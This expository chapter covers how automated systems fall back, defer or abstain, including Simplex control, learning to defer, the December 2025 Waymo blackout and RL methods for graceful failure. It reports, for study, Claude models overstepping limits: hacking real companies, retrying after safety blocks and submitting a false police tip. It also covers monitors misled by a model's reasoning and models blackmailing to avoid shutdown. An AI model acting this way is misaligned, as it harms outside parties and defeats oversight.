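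A partial answer often serves the user better than no answer. A landing aid that cannot locate the runway in the image can still show the distance from satellite navigation, provided the display makes clear which part is missing. A chatbot that receives a message about self-harm in Hausa, for which Onuoha and colleagues' audit found no safety data, could send a fixed reply with the number of a local crisis service. Hausa speakers can write and check one reply far more easily than check everything the model might generate. The reply helps only if the system recognises the topic, which may be hard in Hausa.

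Handing over to a person takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to remain safe over that distance after it requests a handover.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects outside the system as well as inside it. A software agent can edit a copy of a file or draft an email, and a person can discard the result. Once the agent has sent the email, deleting it from the outbox changes nothing for the recipient.

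### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. One of its examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

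The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Engineers first calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to keep the system safe. At each time step, the module checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the system out of that region. If it could, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and the module checks the distance to the next obstacle ten times a second. If the learned controller accelerates at its maximum of 2 m/s² until the next check, the car will travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 15.2²/(2 × 5) = 23.1 metres. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller if the obstacle is less than 24.6 metres away.

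The simple controller also has an assured region, which here is dry roads. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the rule would switch to it too late, and the car could hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h.

Simplex makes uneven assurance easier to manage because the proof has to cover only the simple controller and the decision module that switches between controllers. Pagetti's hybrid design for the collision-avoidance networks follows the same pattern, with a safety net as the simple controller. However, the decision module needs accurate data on the state of the system. If it relies on the same camera as the learned controller and the camera misses a pedestrian, the module will register a clear road and leave the learned controller in control. Perception also rarely has a simple substitute. For example, nobody knows how to write a short, verifiable program that finds pedestrians.

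### Stopping safely

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This leaves open where the car stops, which could be a parking space, a hard shoulder or the middle lane of a motorway.

The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the concept. This affects how a car is classified. At Level 4 of driving automation, the system handles its own fallback, while at Level 3 it relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car awaiting remote help fits Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably the better label.

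A landing aircraft's closest equivalent to a safe stop is a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. This requires fuel, engine power and clear airspace. The risk of stopping also depends on how many systems stop at once. Other drivers can go around one stopped taxi, but several hundred could bring a city's traffic to a standstill.

### A procedure for choosing

Developers can narrow the choice in four steps, most of which they can work through before the system enters service:

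1. Estimate how long the system has before continuing, or waiting, causes harm. Exclude every fallback that takes longer than that, using its speed under heavy demand.
2. Exclude fallbacks whose conditions do not hold. Check in particular whether the event that triggered the fallback could also have disabled it.
3. For each remaining option, add the cost of the delay to the probability of failure multiplied by the resulting harm. Damage that someone can repair counts at the cost of the repair, and irreversible damage counts in full.
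4. Choose the option with the lowest total, give it a time limit, and decide in advance what the system will do when the limit expires.

The time available can change within a single task. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft takes 77 seconds to reach the runway from the far end of the landing cone, three nautical miles out, but only 2 seconds from the near end. A warning to the crew may be enough at the far end, but a handover at the near end can work only if a pilot is already watching the runway and ready to act.

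The third step needs numbers, which are usually rough. Suppose a driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed. It can cross by itself, wait for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to cross, or pull over and park. The losses below are invented and measured in minutes of blocked traffic. A crossing error counts as 40,000 minutes, and the car makes one in every 10,000 crossings at an ordinary junction or one in every 2,000 at a crowded one. The operator prevents three-quarters of these errors. Parking counts as 7 minutes for the abandoned trip, if there is space at the kerb.

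| Action | Ordinary junction, 30-second wait | Ordinary junction, 20-minute wait | Crowded junction, 30-second wait | Crowded junction, 20-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross alone | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask and wait | 1.5 | 21 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Pull over and park | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Each action is best in at least one column. At the ordinary junction, asking is better than crossing alone only if the wait is under three minutes. A car that always asks when it is unsure would therefore choose well on most days but badly when the operators are busy.

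### Deferring to an expert

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every abstention, as if the person who takes over were equally good at everything. Learning to defer drops this assumption. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel train a model to take account of the person who will decide when it does not. With an added charge c for the expert's time, the expected loss on an input is

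(1 − s) × (model's expected loss) + s × (expert's expected loss + c)

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. If the expert's expected loss is the same on every input, this reduces to Chow's rule.

The difference matters when the model and the expert do poorly on different inputs. In this invented example, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, Chow's rule assigns a loss of 0.2 to abstaining, and using the expert's time adds a loss of 0.05.

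| Scan | Model is right | Expert is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, common disease | 95% | 90% | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred | 60% | 55% | Abstain | Answer |
| Unusual patient history | 85% | 99% | Answer | Defer |

On the blurred scan, the expert would do slightly worse than the model, so deferring would waste the expert's time. With the unusual history, the model is confident enough to pass Chow's threshold, but an expert who has read the patient's file is much more likely to be right. The approach is also limited because it assumes that either the model or the expert must answer. When the scan is blurred, taking another one would probably be better.

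Madras and his co-authors tested learning to defer on criminal-justice and health records, using simulated decision-makers. It improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system, even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it on examples that record both the correct label and the expert's answer. The loss on each example is

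−log p(correct label) − [expert was right] × log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for a given input, label y is correct with probability η_y and the expert is right with probability q. The average loss is then lowest when the network gives label y a score of η_y/(1 + q) and "defer" a score of q/(1 + q). The "defer" output is therefore the highest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label.

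For example, suppose three labels have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the expert is right 80% of the time on such inputs, the labels' best scores are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06, and the best score for "defer" is 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the leading label scores 0.44 and "defer" scores 0.38, so the system answers.

The guarantee applies to the best possible scores, which a trained network may not reach. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that the network's scores can imply an impossible success rate for the expert. Solving the formula for q gives p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)), so a "defer" score of 0.6 implies the expert is right 150% of the time.

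Two further problems arise outside the assured region. The system uses data to learn when the model and the expert are each likely to be right, so it has little basis for comparing them on inputs unlike any in that data. The method also treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, but a radiologist who receives only hard scans, and ten times as many of them as before, may become less accurate.

### Robots that ask for help

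KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. The language model proposes several possible next actions, and the system adds an option for "none of these".
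2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold that the developers set on calibration tasks with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, both are above the threshold and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", its probability might be 0.9, and the robot would act without asking.

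With a threshold calibrated for 85% coverage, the remaining options include a correct one in at least 85% of tasks. If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the robot succeeds in at least 85% of tasks. But the error rate can exceed 15% in the tasks where only one option remains and the robot acts without asking. If the robot asks for help in 60 of every 100 tasks, up to 15 of the 40 it does alone could go wrong.

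If each step of a five-step task independently had an 85% chance of including the right option, the chance that all five did would be only 44%. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct option at any step. The guarantee still assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that somebody is available to answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

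The second of those assumptions failed for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation came in faster than operators could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

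Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some news reports wrongly described the stops as 1,500 stalled cars.

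A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 operators can together clear 40 requests a minute, and demand rises tenfold from 20 requests a minute to 200. The backlog then grows by 160 a minute. After five minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 20 minutes to reach an operator. In a fleet the size of Waymo's that day, nearly every car would then be waiting, and the backlog would level off only because waiting cars make no new requests. In the earlier example of the ordinary junction, asking stops being worthwhile when the wait reaches three minutes, which happens 45 seconds into this surge.

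Doubling the number of operators would still leave 120 requests a minute unanswered. Reducing the number of requests would be more effective. If the cars could recognise a blackout and sent a tenth as many requests during one, demand would return to 20 a minute.

It is less clear how many operators were working that day. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. But the county transportation authority, SFCTA, says the company declined to give the ratio of operators to cars at a hearing in March. Smith suggests that managing the queue badly can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone. Some of the cars were blocking one another, so operators may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

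The same event overwhelmed other kinds of help. A passenger whose car stopped near a busy junction tried customer support for about three minutes, then got out and walked, according to Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Emergency dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and one of them was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. These figures come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also describes some of the effects on the city:

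- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Firefighters had to move a car that was blocking the road to the burning substation.
- Stopped cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one of them by 41 minutes.
- The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. By then it was directing the fleet to pull over and park, but a car already stuck in a junction may not be able to reach the kerb. Waymo says first responders had to move two cars, while the city counts at least four such incidents and believes its staff underreported them. The city accepts that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

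Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings partly support this view, but they don't show how well the cars would have done without confirmation, because Waymo does not separate the crossings an operator approved from the rest. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,300, with 95% confidence.

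Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and had not yet adapted them as the service grew to its current size. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. A company manager told the hearing that with that information, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should reduce the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes a human check under unusual conditions, so the company needs good evidence that the cars can cross junctions with dark signals safely without help.

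A fix for blackouts will not cover every event that stops many cars at once. Koopman called the December failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). According to the city, its dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline in June 2025 without an effective response. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. In November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) described a restriction imposed after encounters with construction zones.

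San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Waymo argues in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator needs to address in its current rule-making. The queue calculation supports the city's position on this point, because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the fleet, and normal service gives little indication of how the operators will cope.

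### Software agents that kept going

For a software agent, the fallback is often easy to choose. Waiting usually does little harm and some actions cannot be undone, so an agent that is unsure whether it may act should stop and ask. In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published reports describing models that failed to do this.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The exercises were meant to take place in a simulation, so evidence of a real system was a sign that the model had left the conditions in which its actions were acceptable. The models responded differently:

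- **Claude Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs of reality, and it still carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most replays it continued.
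- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In its July report on the incidents, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic says it most wants to see a model recognise a real target and stop without being prompted. The internal model's replays suggest that one such stop is weak evidence of a reliable fallback. The Opus 4.6 incident points to a simpler requirement, that an agent have a working way to end its task.

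The Mythos 5 incident also suggests that an agent should not be the only judge of whether it has left its permitted conditions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier part of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the signs, but it discounted them while pursuing the task.

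Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described at least part of its surroundings as fake. This time it was correct, which makes it hard to know how well the rates predict behaviour on real systems. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

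A wrapper can enforce a stop from outside the model. Anthropic's coding product has a classifier that reviews each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic checked whether this classifier would have intervened in three of the incidents, and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal model's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three denials in a row, the product falls back to asking the user whether to proceed.

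The wrapper can also make the same error as the model. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Mistaken beliefs about a simulation do not explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model exceeded the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

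Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude mostly worked around obstacles, such as restrictions on data or the limits of its own tools, when it should have stopped. It also wrongly submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents.

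The agent should have stopped at each restriction and reported that it could not finish the task. Training that rewards only finished tasks can make such reports less likely. Submitting the form is an example of an action that needs approval beforehand, because the agent cannot undo it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the form contained an invented tip to the police and that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access in all its internal tests. Without live access, an agent under test can still make the same mistake, but the false tip does not reach the police.

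## Training a model to abstain, stop or ask for help

Besides controlling a model from outside with monitors, thresholds and blocked actions, developers can train it to choose the fallback itself. But the usual way of training language models encourages guessing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

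Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests create the same incentive to guess. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 30, it will score about three points higher than an equally knowledgeable model that says it doesn't know, but it will also make about 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the leading benchmarks to change how they score answers, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the main incentive in place.

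The simplest correction is to give 1 point for success, c points for falling back and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. An attempt with probability p of success earns p points on average, so it scores higher on average than falling back only when p is greater than c. This is Chow's rule in terms of rewards, with c now the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for it. The model isn't given p, so it has to learn from its scores which attempts tend to fail.

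### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, are ambiguous, or concern events after the model's training. The team also made standard mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting necessary information. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

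The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, with the models they were trained from. The extra training had improved accuracy, but abstention fell by 24% on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, though results from a third series, Tülu 3, support it. Its abstention improved in most scenarios during the earlier stages of training, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

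In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often had the information they needed to abstain on unanswerable mathematics problems. They interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. Sometimes a model failed by reasoning in circles until it ran out of space, and in more than half of those cases it could correctly abstain at one of the interruptions. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier that used the model's internal values could also usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers used such a classifier to decide when to steer a model towards abstaining, one small model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by one percentage point.

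All of these models are old now. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers newer ones. Its *AA-Omniscience Index* rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the later standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

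Most of that score can come from knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and it varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and in November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a low rate does not make a model useful, since a model can reach zero by declining every question. In the standings that GPT-6 Astra led, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

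### Why rewarding the fallback can fail

That is also what can happen when developers simply add a reward for falling back. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities that a model succeeds, falls back and errs on a given task. Standard methods, called policy gradients, adjust the model to increase its average reward:

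J = p_S + c·p_F

Early in training, a model may succeed in 20% of its attempts. If c is 0.4, falling back earns twice as much as trying and is usually easier to learn. The model soon falls back nearly every time, so it gets almost no chance to learn to do the task.

This trap is severe because the pressure to change fades as the model settles on one outcome. Arora and colleagues prove that as that outcome's probability approaches 1, the pressure shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the others. Suppose the model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time. In the simplest case, with one adjustable number behind each outcome, the pressure to raise the number for success is p_S(1 − J), or 0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006.

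Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

J′ = (1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E)

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. The logarithm drops without limit as a probability approaches zero, so success is still worth pursuing when it is rare. In the same example, the pressure towards success is 0.594, about a hundred times as strong.

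The change keeps the model practising but leads to some extra errors. Suppose that attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability q, and that the model can choose only how often to try. If q is at least c, the best policy under J′ is to try every time, as it is under the simple reward. If q is lower, the best policy under the simple reward is never to try, but under J′ it is to try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that is a quarter of the time.

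### The algorithm

For each task, GracefulRL proceeds as follows:

1. The model makes N attempts, and a program marks each as a success, a fallback or an error.
2. Every success receives a weight of (1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε), where N_S and N_F count the successes and fallbacks. Every fallback receives only the second part, and every error receives zero.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average weight, then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

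The constant ε limits the effect of a single lucky success. Suppose 32 attempts produce 1 success, 25 fallbacks and 6 errors, with c = 0.4 and ε = 1. The table compares the update for each attempt under the two objectives. Only the signs and relative sizes matter.

| Outcome | Attempts | Simple reward | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.656 | +0.293 |
| Fallback | 25 | +0.056 | −0.007 |
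| Error | 6 | −0.344 | −0.021 |

The simple reward makes falling back more likely even though some of the model's attempts succeeded, while GracefulRL makes it slightly less likely. If every attempt had failed, GracefulRL would also have made falling back more likely, so a model can still learn to give up on tasks it can't do.

### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues first trained a small network to cross a maze within 50 steps. It could also walk to a safe square along an open passage, which counted as falling back. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With c = 0.4, two standard methods taught the network to walk to the safe square every time, although every maze had a solution. With one of these methods, the network stopped using the safe square altogether at c = 0.1, and at c = 0.2 it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving.

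GracefulRL solved more mazes with fewer errors than two stronger alternatives. With c = 0.8, however, it also collapsed into always choosing the safe square when it had only 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it had 64. The proof that the pressure to improve persists applies to the exact objective, but real training estimates that objective from a limited number of attempts.

In the mathematics experiment, the team trained two small Qwen3 models on about 17,000 problems. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful and avoiding guesses (c = 0.8), and the reward for abstaining matched the instruction. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at c = 0 to 8.9% at c = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

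These figures also show that the model is still far from following the rule it was meant to learn. Its success rate was at most 20.9% under the boldest instruction, and so at most 17.8% under the most careful one, which means at least a third of the answers it still gave there were wrong. If it had answered only when its chance of success exceeded 80%, fewer than a fifth would have been wrong.

The model's written reasoning sometimes includes a sensible reason for abstaining. In a problem about drawing marbles from an urn, the model derived 5/3 as the product of two whole numbers. It wrote that this was impossible and that it had therefore probably made a mistake, and it abstained.

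In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses if they uncover a mine. The model must decide at every turn whether to continue, and it cannot take back a move. Uncovering every safe square within 12 turns counted as a success, and avoiding the mines without finishing counted as a fallback. All 500 test boards could be solved without guessing.

| Training method | c | Solved | Fell back | Error |
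|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| Standard policy gradient | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With c = 0.5, caution also improved the success rate. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines leads the model to positions from which it can finish more safely. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the gain could be luck. The timing of the errors is more informative, because the model that earned points only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble might still help it finish but a safe move would not. A software agent near its time limit would face the same incentive.

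These experiments used small models, and none involved coding agents or long tasks. Developers would also have to define the fallback for each kind of work. For a coding agent, the fallback might be to restore the original files, and a program has to be able to check that the agent did so.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence and leave the decision to a threshold. In a method called RLCR, which Arora and colleagues used for comparison, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

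y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore gains both from stating its confidence accurately and from being right more often.

This approach lets a developer change the threshold after training. However, GracefulRL achieved more successes at the same error rate in Arora and colleagues' mathematics tests. During RLCR training, the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then fell while its confidence scores kept improving. The smaller model only stated confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so changing the threshold gives a developer only a few distinct settings.

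The formula may explain part of the lost accuracy. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17, so the reward gives little incentive to improve on problems the model usually fails. RLCR might have performed better with its developers' own settings. Even then, a confidence score for one final answer does not directly show whether an agent should make its next move in a game like Minesweeper.

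### From mathematics to other questions

Arora and colleagues also ran their mathematics-trained model on a sample of AbstentionBench, which covers subjects including medicine, history and moral questions. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). The average F1 rose from 0.472 with c = 0.2 to 0.677 with c = 0.8. A version of Qwen3 with ordinary instruction training scored 0.590.

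The instructions evidently still had an effect outside mathematics, but the scores are less impressive than they look. About 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.45 over the whole sample, for an F1 of about 0.62. The comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets, but the careful model seems to score only slightly better than one that never answers. The benchmark also counts abstaining on a hard but answerable question as a mistake, although the training encourages the model to abstain on such questions.

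A model trained on mathematics to abstain when it is likely to be wrong might instead have learned to abstain when the algebra gets long. The two rules may rarely differ on mathematics problems, but only abstaining based on likely error would help with a question about a drug.

### Learning the wrong goal

Researchers call the general problem *goal misgeneralization*. A model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right of the level. In 2022 Langosco and co-authors trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

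Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent this. They studied what happens when such examples are rarer. In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the best average reward. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it can easily produce such a mouse.

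Their remedy is minimax-regret training, which prepares the agent for the worst case. Regret in a maze is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has low average regret but high regret in every maze where the cheese has moved. The training aims to minimise the agent's greatest regret in any maze, while an adversary keeps choosing mazes where the regret is high.

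An ideal agent that sees the whole maze has no regret in any maze. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε in every maze, and therefore also on average over any mix of mazes, regardless of how common each kind was in training.

In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing mazes. Ordinary training failed in two of the three tasks unless about 10% of the training mazes were revealing. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. When there were none, they worked only if the adversary could edit mazes to move the cheese. In a more complex task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable reward was inaccurate. The approach can therefore uncover weakly covered regions that developers overlooked, but only if their simulator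 can produce those regions and score behaviour there correctly.

### Asking an expert

When developers cannot produce the missing situations, the agent can ask for help when it meets one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Trinh and co-authors, who studied agents that detect unfamiliar situations and give up some reward to ask an expert for the right action. Suppose that a right action earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, the expert is always right, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1. Asking then earns 0.9, so the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 90%. The 0.9 plays the same role as the reward c, with the expert as the fallback.

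It is hard for an agent to learn when to ask for help through ordinary training. An agent that reaches the coin in every training level is penalised each time it asks and gains nothing, so reinforcement learning trains it never to ask. It then needs a separate signal that something has changed, and that signal has all the weaknesses of the detection scores. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle contains the same coin, walls and obstacles as the training levels, so a detector might well rate it as familiar.

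### How earlier training shapes later behaviour

Developers usually train a model in stages, and training it to abstain may be only one of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (May 2026) studied how the order of stages affects agents in simple mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, then trained most of them to reach a second. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

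The training didn't determine how an agent should choose between a new pair of objects, but the choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that played no part in the second stage. When the two target objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's new features, so reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

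If large models behave similarly, a late stage of training on abstention will not simply replace what the model learned before. Language models provide some evidence of this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

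Earlier research had shown that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well Anthropic's alignment training carries over to situations unlike the training examples. They found that training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though it had only given advice in training. Documents about Claude's intended values and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

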